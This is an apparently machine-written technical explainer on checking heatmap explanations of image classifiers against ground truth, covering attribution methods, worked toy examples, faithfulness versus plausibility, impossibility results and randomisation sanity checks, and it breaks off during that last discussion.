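# Checking heatmap explanations of image classifiers against ground truth

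## Heatmap explanations and three kinds of ground truth

An image classifier is a function that takes an image, as an array of pixel values, and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as cow, sheep and fire engine, or tumour and no tumour. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, long chains of simple computations whose millions of parameters are learned from labelled examples. The raw score for a class is its logit. A last step, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. Neither the logits nor the probabilities show which part of the image led to them.

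Heatmaps, or saliency maps, are a common attempt to fill that gap. A heatmap is an array the size of the image that scores each pixel or region by its importance to the prediction, usually shown as a layer of colour over the image. A pixel's score is its attribution, and a rule for computing these scores is an attribution method. Most heatmaps are post hoc explanations, meaning they are computed after training for a classifier that was not designed to produce them. In *Explainable Deep Learning*, a guide for newcomers, Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020) warn that people interpret the same heatmap differently, especially when they do not know which method produced it.

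Checking a heatmap is harder than making one. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Feature attribution, which includes heatmaps, was the most popular kind of explanation, at 70.6%, and respondents reported 16 different feature attribution techniques. When asked about difficulties, 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

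One way to check a heatmap is to compare it with ground truth, which the experimenter knows independently of the heatmap. The ground truth is usually a mask, a marked set of pixels. A mask can mark the object, the pixels that carry information about the label, or the pixels the classifier used, and a heatmap can match one of these and miss the others.

### How the main methods compute a score

Ras and colleagues sort the methods into two families. Backpropagation methods send a signal from the output back through the network's layers. Perturbation methods change the image and compare the outputs. Below, f(x) is the logit of the class in question for image x, and xᵢ is the value of pixel i.

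The gradient is the simplest case. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image. The weights of that function are the partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ, and one backward pass computes them all. The heatmap shows their absolute values, so a high score means that a small change to the pixel would move the logit a lot. A common variant, gradient × input, multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value and keeps the sign.

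Gradients mislead where the function has flattened out. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with a single input: f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. This function climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays level. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the input has plainly made the difference between 0 and 1. Their method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line that runs to the real image from a reference input x′, an "empty" image such as a black one:

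IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the full change. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough to approximate the integral.

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, divide up the logit itself. Their method, LRP for short, treats f(x) as the "relevance" of the output neuron and hands it back layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. Suppose neuron i, with activation aᵢ, feeds neuron k through a connection of weight wᵢₖ. It then inherits a share of k's relevance in proportion to what it supplied:

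R(i←k) = R(k) × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

A neuron with relevance 6 whose two inputs supplied 2 and 1 passes back 4 and 2. The total stays the same in every layer, so the pixel scores add up to the logit. Bach and colleagues state that this condition does not determine the scores, since many ways of sharing out the relevance satisfy it, including some that make no sense as explanations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, lists several common rules, including one that amplifies positive contributions.

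Grad-CAM works on a coarser grid. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of feature maps, small grids in which each cell registers how strongly some learned pattern is present in one part of the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute a weight αₖ for each feature map Aₖ by averaging the gradient of the logit over the map's cells. They then add up the weighted maps and drop whatever is negative, on the ground that negative cells probably belong to other classes:

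heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

In the networks they describe, the result has 14 × 14 cells. Stretched to the size of the photograph, it becomes the soft blob often seen in medical papers. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, object to the averaging step because it treats a feature map as equally relevant everywhere in the image, which dilutes the signal from something small, such as a lesion.

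Perturbation methods need no access to the network's internals. Occlusion maps go back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013). To make one, you slide a patch across the image and record how far the logit falls at each position, which is f(x) minus f of the image with the patch covered. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) covers many places at once. It draws small random grids of zeros and ones, enlarges them smoothly to the size of the image, shifts each by a random amount, multiplies the image by each mask and runs the classifier on the results. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes a pixel's score as "the mean prediction when a given pixel is included". The grids start small because switching single pixels on and off can change the classifier's output sharply, and because a smaller set of possible masks requires fewer samples.

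*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which divides an image into superpixels, patches of adjoining pixels that look alike. LIME greys out random subsets of these patches, records the classifier's output each time, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which patches are present. The fit gives more weight to samples close to the original image, and each patch's coefficient is its score. Ribeiro and colleagues aim for local fidelity, which is agreement with the classifier on inputs close to the image being explained. They note that the presence or absence of patches cannot explain a classifier that labels any sepia-toned photograph "retro".

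SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, and treats pixels or patches as the players. Patches are added to an empty image one at a time, and the score of patch i is the change in the output when it is added, averaged over all possible orders. An exact calculation with d patches takes 2ᵈ evaluations, and Sarpong and Commey note that this is generally infeasible beyond about 20 patches. Lundberg and Lee therefore estimate the values with a weighted linear fit much like LIME's, choosing the weights so that the full solution equals the Shapley values.

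### Three pixels by hand

These methods often give different heatmaps for the same prediction, and they can all be correct, as a classifier small enough to check by hand shows. It takes an image of three pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and its logit is f(x) = 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 2x₃. For the image (0, 1, 0.5), the logit is 0 + 3 − 1 = 2.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
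| Value in the image | 0 (black) | 1 (white) | 0.5 (grey) |
| Gradient | 4 | 3 | −2 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| Occlusion with black | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| Occlusion with mid-grey | −2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| RISE, each pixel kept half the time | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The gradient ranks pixel 1 first because brightening it slightly would raise the logit faster than brightening any other pixel. But pixel 1 is black and contributes nothing to the logit of 2, so gradient × input gives it zero and ranks pixel 2 first. Blacking out one pixel at a time produces the same three numbers as gradient × input. So do Integrated Gradients with a black reference input and LRP, because this classifier is linear and has no constant term.

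If the patch is mid-grey instead of black, pixel 1 gets −2 because the logit would be 4 if that pixel were grey. Its darkness therefore counts as evidence against the class. Pixel 3 drops to zero only because it was already grey. A plain LIME fit that greys out single pixels gives exactly these numbers, and so does SHAP with a grey reference input.

The RISE scores are all positive, even for pixel 3, which lowers the logit. A RISE score is an average output, not a contribution, so only the differences between pixels are meaningful. A fourth pixel with weight zero would score 1 in the RISE row and zero in every other row.

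The gradient describes the effect of a small change to the actual image, while the occlusion scores depend on a comparison with black or grey. It is easy to see which comparison each row uses when there are only three pixels, but not when looking at a coloured overlay on an X-ray. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes such assumptions, and that a heatmap is meaningful only together with them.

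### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between the plausibility and the faithfulness of an explanation. The paper is about systems that process language, but both terms have become standard for images too. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. A heatmap's plausibility therefore depends on how well it matches where people expect the evidence to be, and its faithfulness on how well it matches what the classifier computed.

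Either can occur without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explanation system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the nicer-looking explanations accompany correct outputs, but the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for how the model reached it.

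They also argue that human judgement cannot test faithfulness. People who already understood the model would not need the explanation, and people who do not understand the model have nothing to compare the explanation with. Annotators' labels cannot test faithfulness either, because they show what the model should rely on, and a wrong prediction needs explaining as much as a right one. Yet in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1% of respondents had compared explanations with expert knowledge, which tests plausibility, and 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

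Jacovi and Goldberg's argument against using annotations to test whether heatmaps are faithful holds when the annotations express an opinion about where the evidence should be. Taken literally, it would rule out all comparisons between heatmaps and annotations as tests of faithfulness. But it does not apply when the experimenter has designed the experiment to know what the classifier uses, which is why some ground-truth tests are worth running. Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness is better treated as a matter of degree, since an explanation simplifies the model and so always loses something.

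### A cow on grass

Picture a photograph of a cow standing on grass, and a classifier that labels it "cow".

The object region is the set of pixels that people mark as the object (here, the cow) or as the evidence for the label. An annotator can outline it without knowing anything about the classifier or the rest of the dataset.

The informative region consists of the pixels statistically associated with the label in the data. If most of the cows in the collection stand on grass and most of the other animals do not, the grass is informative too. Adding enough horses in meadows and cows on beaches would make the grass in this photograph uninformative, even though the photograph itself stays the same. Backgrounds in real collections do carry information. *Noise or Signal* (2020), a study of image backgrounds, reports that models trained only on backgrounds classified images with 40–50% accuracy,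 compared with 11% for guessing.

The used region is the set of pixels that affect this classifier's output, and it can differ between two classifiers that give the same answer for the same photograph. One may depend on the shape of the cow's head and the other on the grass. The second has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the same example, noting that detecting grass is a successful strategy if cows are on grassland for most of the training data. It also mentions a network that might label a green hillside with no animals "herd of grazing sheep".

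There is good evidence that ordinary classifiers depend on backgrounds. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows an automatic labelling system's output for three photographs of cows. For a cow on an Alpine pasture, the system returned "cow" with a score of 0.99, alongside "pasture" and "grass". For a cow on a beach, it returned "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow". For a cow in another unusual scene, the closest label was "mammal". These photographs are weak evidence because they differ in more than the background, but larger tests point the same way. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) compared whole images with objects cut out of their surroundings and with backgrounds alone. Removing the natural context lowered the classifiers' accuracy by about 12–16 percentage points. Given only the backgrounds, six representative models still chose the correct class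 13.3% of the time on average. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the correct one.

These figures are averages over many images, so they show that classifiers use backgrounds but not whether the grass mattered for this cow. *Noise or Signal* and *How Far Is Too Far?* also measure different things. Training a model from scratch on backgrounds shows what information the backgrounds contain, while the 13.3% measures what the tested classifiers could do when given only backgrounds.

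Early work on heatmaps tended to treat the region a classifier uses as if it were the object itself. Simonyan and colleagues wrote that one can expect the pixels with the largest gradients to correspond to the object's location, and they entered their maps in an object-localisation competition. Selvaraju and colleagues listed localising the target class among the marks of a good visual explanation. Both are reasonable as long as the classifier uses the object. Petsiuk and colleagues gave the counterexample of a classifier that answers "car" partly because of the road. A heatmap that marks the road is then correct, but comparing it with a box around the car counts this as a mistake. Users can make the same error by eye. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that someone shown an accurate heatmap of a shortcut may well call it bad because they expected a different one.

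Sundararajan and colleagues faced this difficulty when Integrated Gradients marked pixels on the leaf as well as on the insect in a photograph of a cabbage butterfly. The method may have been wrong, or the classifier may really have used the leaf. They could not think of an empirical test that separated errors in the method from errors in the model, or either from the side effects of altering the image, so they turned to axioms, properties that any acceptable method should have.

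An outline drawn by a person shows where the object is, so it is suitable for judging a heatmap's plausibility or its usefulness for finding things. It is evidence about faithfulness only if there is separate reason to believe that the classifier uses the object. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, who score their own heatmaps against such outlines, describe them as a proxy. They write that when a model depends on context that goes with the target, a heatmap can be well localised but unfaithful, or faithful but badly localised.

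To know which region of an image is informative, an experimenter has to control the images, for instance by making a dataset and planting the pattern that decides the label. A classifier that does well on such images must be using at least some of that pattern. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* names synthetic datasets like these as one of two ways around the lack of ground truth for attributions. The other is to use scores that don't require ground truth.

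To establish the used region, the experimenter must control the classifier as well, building or training it so that they know which pixels can change the output. The three-pixel classifier is the smallest possible example, since its formula describes it completely.

No such mask exists for an ordinary trained network. Every parameter can be inspected, but the logit results from millions of them acting together, and no single value in the computation gives the grass's contribution. Removing the grass to see whether the logit falls measures the response to a different image. Sundararajan and colleagues caution that the score may fall because the training data contained nothing like the altered image, and Petsiuk and colleagues observe that a classifier may label an oval piece of a photograph on a blank canvas "balloon". Even a perfectly clean removal can mislead. If the cow and the grass are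 each enough for the label, the logit stays high when either is removed, and an experimenter who removes one at a time will conclude that the classifier used neither.

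## Why one prediction can have many different heatmaps

Replacing a black patch with a grey one changed every occlusion score of the three-pixel classifier, even though the image and classifier stayed the same. That classifier was linear, so each pixel had a fixed weight. In a real network, the effect of one pixel depends on others, so changing what the pixels are replaced with can move all the credit from one pixel to another.

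### The reference input

Suppose a classifier takes two pixels as input and outputs their product, f(x) = x₁x₂, so that it responds only when both are bright. In the image (1, 1), both pixels are white and the output is 1. Integrated Gradients with a black reference input, (0, 0), gives each pixel a score of 0.5. On the straight line from black to the image, both pixels rise together from 0 to 1. The gradient for each pixel equals the value of the other, which averages 0.5 along the line. With (1, 0) as the reference input, pixel 1 stays white along the whole line, so it scores 0 and pixel 2 scores 1.

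Both pairs of scores add up to 1, the full change in the output, so we can't use completeness to choose between them. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference input whose output is near zero, because the attributions then divide up the output itself. That doesn't help here either, since f is zero at both (0, 0) and (1, 0).

They call the black image the natural choice for object recognition. But any pixel that is black in the photograph then scores zero, like pixel 1 in the three-pixel example, even if the classifier relies on its darkness. With a white reference input, white pixels score zero instead. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), a study of image classifiers, connects the choice of reference input with "missingness", or what it means for a feature to be absent. No pixel value always represents absence in a photograph.

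The choice of reference input also affects results on real networks. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a test on 500 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It used DiffID, a measure that tracks the classifier's output as high-scoring pixels are added or removed, where higher is better. Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with an all-zero reference input, 0.272 with the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The paper's own method, which takes a different path from the reference input to the image, varied by only 0.032 across the same three. Its average score was steadier, but that does not guarantee that the individual heatmaps stayed the same. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that tests which delete pixels are sensitive to a similar choice, because the value that replaces those pixels affects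 which method scores best, even for a linear model.

A common remedy is to average over many reference inputs. *FRInGe* (2026) describes several versions, including Expected Gradients, which usually draws the reference inputs from the data. Averaging makes the result depend less on any single image, but someone still has to choose the collection. In the two-pixel example, a collection that is one quarter (0, 0) and three quarters (1, 0) gives average scores of 0.125 and 0.875, and a different mixture gives different scores. Drawing from the data at least avoids reference inputs unlike anything the model has seen, a problem that *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) raises for language models.

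Even with the same reference input, methods can take different paths from it to the image. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of f(x) = min(x₁, x₂), with reference input (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients follows the straight line between them and gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line and x₂ never affects the output. The Shapley value switches on one feature at a time and averages over both orders. Whichever feature comes second raises the output from 0 to 1, so each gets one half. Both answers are sensible, since raising or lowering x₂ a little would change nothing, but setting it to 0 would reduce the output to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues write that "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

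Axioms for heatmap methods rule out some methods but still leave more than one. One set of axioms, which includes completeness, allows any method that adds up gradients along a path from the reference input to the image. If the method must also treat interchangeable features alike, the only single path left is the straight line, but averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value, can also satisfy the axioms. The axioms also don't determine which reference input to use, because they take it as given.

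### When either pixel is enough

In a photograph of a cow on grass, either the cow or the grass can be enough for a classifier to produce the label. The simplest example of this is a classifier that computes OR on two pixels, outputting 1 if at least one is active and 0 otherwise. When both are active, blacking out either one leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives both pixels zero. The Shapley value averages each pixel's contribution over the two orders in which the pixels can be added. The first pixel added raises the output to 1 and the second changes nothing, so each pixel gets one half.

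Occlusion correctly shows that neither pixel is necessary, and the Shapley values correctly show that the pair is responsible for the output, with equal credit to each pixel. Readers go wrong if they take the occlusion map to mean that the classifier ignores these pixels, or the Shapley map to mean that removing one pixel would halve the output.

The product classifier from before computes AND on black-and-white pixels, since both must be active. OR gives the same score when both pixels are active, so that score alone doesn't show which function the classifier computes. For methods that need gradients, OR can be written as x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂.

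| Scores of the two pixels in the image (1, 1) | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Occlusion with black | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated Gradients from black | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Shapley value from black | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

Under AND, blacking out one pixel drops the output to 0, while under OR it leaves the output unchanged. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give the same heatmap for both classifiers. The gradient and occlusion give different heatmaps for the two, but each method's scores add up to 2 for AND and 0 for OR, so they aren't shares of the output.

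### Changes that leave every prediction alone

So far the classifier has stayed fixed while the method varied. One can also keep the method fixed and change the classifier without changing any of its predictions.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, start from the softmax, where the probability of class i is exp(fᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(fⱼ) over all classes. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies each exponential by exp(g(x)), which cancels, so every probability stays the same for every image. But the gradient of each logit changes from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇g, and g can be any function.

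For example, suppose the logit for "cow" is 2x₁, the logit for "sheep" is 2x₂, and x₃ is a corner pixel that neither uses. The gradient of the cow logit is (2, 0, 0). Adding 10x₃ to both logits changes this gradient to (2, 0, 10). The corner pixel now looks five times as important as pixel 1, although changing the corner pixel still has no effect on any probability. The original map was also flawed, since it gave pixel 2 a score of zero even though brightening that pixel makes "cow" less likely.

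The argument also applies beyond gradients. In *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, Setpal and Liu (2026) prove a version for HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM whose cells add up exactly to the logit. Adding the same arbitrary map to every class's map leaves the prediction unchanged.

Ordinary training does not rule out such shifts, because the usual loss function, cross-entropy, depends only on the probabilities. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, point out that two training runs could therefore produce classifiers that behave identically around an image but have very different logit gradients. *How to Probe* (2025) illustrates the problem with simple classifiers placed on top of a frozen network. They are designed to make the same predictions with the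 same loss, yet their heatmaps differ vastly. Binary cross-entropy does penalise a shared shift, because it treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question.

Although logit gradients can be anything, they often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because they reflect what images of a class look like, more than how the classifier tells classes apart. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and trained some of them to model the images better as well. They then used each network's gradients to pick out the least relevant pixels for the ordinary network. The gradients of the specially trained networks did this better than the ordinary network's own gradients. This fits their hypothesis, and it is a reason to be cautious about heatmaps that look good, since a map from one classifier can be mistaken for an explanation of another.

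A good reply to the logit-shift argument is to explain the difference between two logits. In the example, the cow logit minus the sheep logit is 2x₁ − 2x₂ both before and after the shift, because 10x₃ cancels. The gradient of this difference is (2, −2, 0), which gives the corner a score of zero and pixel 2 its proper negative score. Setpal and Liu do the same with whole heatmaps by subtracting one class's map from another's. They prove that a shared shift doesn't affect the resulting maps and that together these maps determine the class probabilities.

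Explaining the probability itself also works. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) shows that Grad-CAM applied to the probability of class c, before negative values are dropped, gives a weighted sum of such differences:

heatmap = p_c Σₖ pₖ(E_c − Eₖ)

Here Eₖ is the ordinary map for class k, pₖ is that class's probability, and the sum runs over all the other classes. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities for this reason, except with methods such as Grad-CAM, whose gradients nearly vanish when the classifier is very confident. Logit differences avoid that problem because they don't flatten out as the probability approaches 1.

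Using logit differences removes only the shared shift. The user still has to choose a reference input and a class to compare with, and "cow rather than sheep" may depend on different pixels from "cow rather than horse". Srinivas and Fleuret add that a tiny, very rapid ripple can change gradients drastically. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(10,000x) changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its gradient by 10 for each pixel. Unlike a shared shift, such a ripple can change the predictions slightly, and logit differences do not protect against it.

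### Shifting the input

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of changing the input. They trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that the values ran from −1 to 0, and made a second network for the shifted images. It had the same weights as the first, and they adjusted only the constant terms in its first layer to compensate for the shift. The two networks gave the same output for every digit, and both were 98.3% accurate. They argued that a reliable method should produce the same heatmap for both.

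The plain gradient passed, but gradient × input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with an all-zero reference input failed. A one-pixel example shows why. If f(x) = 4x on the original scale, a white pixel has the value 1 and a gradient × input score of 4, while a black pixel has the value 0 and scores 0. On the shifted scale, the same classifier is f(x) = 4x + 4. The white pixel now has the value 0 and scores 0, while the black pixel has the value −1 and scores −4. All the importance has moved from white to black, although only the numbers used to encode the pixels have changed.

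Integrated Gradients passed when the reference input was a black image on each network's scale (0 for the first, −1 for the second). It failed when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern to the images instead of a single value, because a uniformly black reference no longer matched the shifted images. Of the methods that divide up the output, only PatternAttribution, which derives its reference from how the data vary, passed both tests.

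This is a real hazard because rescaling pixel values is routine, but it comes largely from the choice of reference image. On the shifted scale, an all-zero image is white, so the two Integrated Gradients maps differ because one compares the digit with a black image and the other with a white one. If the experimenter shifts the reference by the same amount as the input image, Integrated Gradients gives identical maps, whatever the pattern of the shift. Researchers who report "a zero reference" therefore need to say what an all-zero image looks like on their scale.

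Rewriting a network's internals can also change its heatmaps, even if its outputs stay the same. Sundararajan and colleagues say that two networks with the same output for every possible input should receive the same attributions, a requirement they call implementation invariance. Gradients and Integrated Gradients meet it because they depend only on the function the network computes. LRP does not, because a different arrangement of layers can divide the relevance differently. This is a defect if the heatmap is supposed to describe how the output responds to the image, but less clearly so if it is supposed to describe the computation inside the network.

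### An impossibility theorem

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value gave AND and OR the same scores, even though the two functions respond differently when a pixel is removed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such pairs exist for practically any behaviour a user might ask about.

Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is defined as before, except that if there are several reference inputs, the model's outputs for them are averaged. They call a method linear if, whenever a model's output is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

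The theorem also makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary within a range around its present value, and some of the reference inputs fall outside that range. Second, the model class includes functions that behave in any chosen way near the image and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this second assumption.

The user wants to know how the output would respond if a feature changed a little. Would it rise or fall? Would it change at all? The second question matters to someone who suspects that a classifier uses a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues treat the answer as a statistical test with two measures of success. For the watermark question, specificity is the probability of correctly answering "no change", and sensitivity is the probability of correctly answering "change". Each is measured on the model where the test does worst. Someone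 who ignores the heatmap and flips a coin gets one half on both, and any other way of guessing trades one off against the other, so that specificity = 1 − sensitivity. The theorem states that no test based only on the scores of a complete and linear method can beat this:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A single grey pixel illustrates the idea of the proof. Its value is 0.5, and the reference input is black, with value 0. Three classifiers, A, B and C, all output 0.5 for both grey and black. As brightness increases from 0.4 to 0.6, A's output rises, B's stays flat and C's falls. Below 0.4, each output follows a straight line to the required value at black. Completeness requires the pixel's score to equal the difference between the two outputs, f(0.5) − f(0), which is zero for all three classifiers. The heatmap is therefore the same whether brightening the pixel would raise the output, lower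 it or leave it unchanged.

The full proof does this for any score and any local behaviour. It keeps the chosen behaviour near the image and adjusts the slope of a line further away until the average output over the reference inputs produces the desired score. Because of linearity, the construction can be applied to one feature without affecting the others. Two models with opposite behaviour can therefore have the same score, and no rule that uses only the score can tell them apart.

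This result concerns what a user can infer from the scores. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) misreports it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both.

The result also covers only the worst case. Without further assumptions, a user has no guarantee of doing better than guessing, but heatmaps may still be more reliable on the networks that training actually produces. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on three image collections, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes). For each, they trained ten networks and took 20 test images and a sample of ten pixels. They varied each pixel by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. SHAP, Integrated Gradients, the gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of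 the image) were all close to guessing at whether the output would rise or fall and at whether it was sensitive to the pixel. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better.

The image results are discouraging, but they concern single pixels, and most people use a heatmap to learn about a larger region, such as a lesion or a watermark. The theorem extends to groups of features, so heatmaps are not guaranteed to be reliable for regions either, but these experiments do not show how often heatmaps mislead at that scale.

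The theorem does not rule out every method or task. Most methods correctly recover the behaviour of a linear model. The gradient reliably answers questions about small enough changes, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for the same question on which complete and linear methods can fail. Occlusion, RISE and LIME are not complete and linear in general, so the theorem does not apply to them, though that does not make them reliable. Integrated Gradients works for a user who only wants to divide the difference in the model's output between this image and a black one among the pixels. The theorem matters when the user relies on the scores to predict what would happen if part of the image changed.

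For that purpose, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the classifier on many altered images and examining the outputs. If there is a limit on how steeply the output can change, enough runs will detect sensitivity to a feature with a probability as close to 1 as desired, and without false alarms. In their example, the user checks whether changing ten watermark pixels by 5% moves the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect such an effect more than 90% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the method is feasible for a small suspicious mark but not for a whole photograph.

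They also discuss two earlier proofs that attribution methods have limits. Fokkema and colleagues proved that methods whose scores vary continuously can fail near a decision boundary, where the best direction to change the input switches abruptly. Han and colleagues proved that every perturbation method has some neighbourhood of inputs where its attributions do not match the model.

### Correlated features and retraining

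In a different impossibility result, Caraker and colleagues show that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be at once faithful to the model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every feature without ties, not that scores add up.

If two features carry the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on the first, and another run an equally good model that relies mostly on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to reverse between the two, so it can't be stable. The only way to avoid this conflict is to rank the features as tied. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer and found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They recommend averaging the importance scores of at least 25 models, which brought reversals below 1%.

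Their rankings describe a feature's overall importance in a model, not the importance of pixels in one image, and their main examples use tables of data. Still, neighbouring pixels are usually highly correlated, so the same conflict should arise for heatmaps. Averaging is useful for finding out which features tend to matter for a task. It is unsuitable for finding out what one particular classifier used, because equally accurate classifiers can use different pixels, and faithful heatmaps should show those differences.

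### How much methods disagree

Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues measured how much six attribution methods disagreed on four tasks. They compared explanations of the same prediction by rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the features in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was below 0.5. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem. Someone can also deliberately change a heatmap while barely affecting the prediction.

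Sarpong and Commey say that the question of which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually badly posed, and comes down to which axioms one prefers. That is right for the two-pixel examples, where every score was correct by its own definition. But it is too generous to heatmaps when a user has a definite question, such as whether blacking out a watermark lowers the output. That question has one answer, and a heatmap that suggests a different one misleads the user.

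Low agreement therefore does not show that all the methods are wrong. High agreement does not show that they are right either, since some methods agree because they are nearly the same calculation. Sarpong and Commey note that one common form of LRP reduces to gradient × input on ReLU networks without constant terms. On those networks, a match between the two maps adds no evidence that either is right.

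## Heatmaps that justify a prediction without accounting for it

Two heatmaps that disagree may both be right, because they measure different things. But a single heatmap can mislead by seeming to justify a prediction when it would look the same if the prediction were different. For example, it can mark the bird in a photograph that the classifier labels "junco", and still mark the bird after someone has scrambled the layers that produced the label.

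### Randomising the weights and the labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this failure. Both compare a method's heatmaps for a trained network with those for a network of the same design that never learned the task. If the two sets look alike, the heatmaps can't depend on what the trained network learned.

The first test replaces learned weights with random numbers. The main version starts at the output layer and works down, randomising one more layer or block at each step until no learned weights remain. Another version randomises only a single layer. The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised them. Adebayo and colleagues required more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled training set, while accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. They give the example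 of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a method produces the same maps for a network trained on those as for one trained on the real diagnoses, its maps don't explain the link between a scan and its diagnosis.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test on Inception v3, a large ImageNet network that they randomised in 17 steps, and ran both the weight and label tests on small networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The methods included the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero each time the signal passes back through a ReLU, which gives unusually crisp maps. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies such a map by a Grad-CAM map. They compared maps using rank correlation and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical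 images and near 0 for unrelated ones.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the weights did. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that this result was partly due to a bug in the code, which had kept the maps identical when the early layers were randomised. But in their own runs, Guided Backpropagation still gave identical maps after they randomised the last layer, which determines the prediction.

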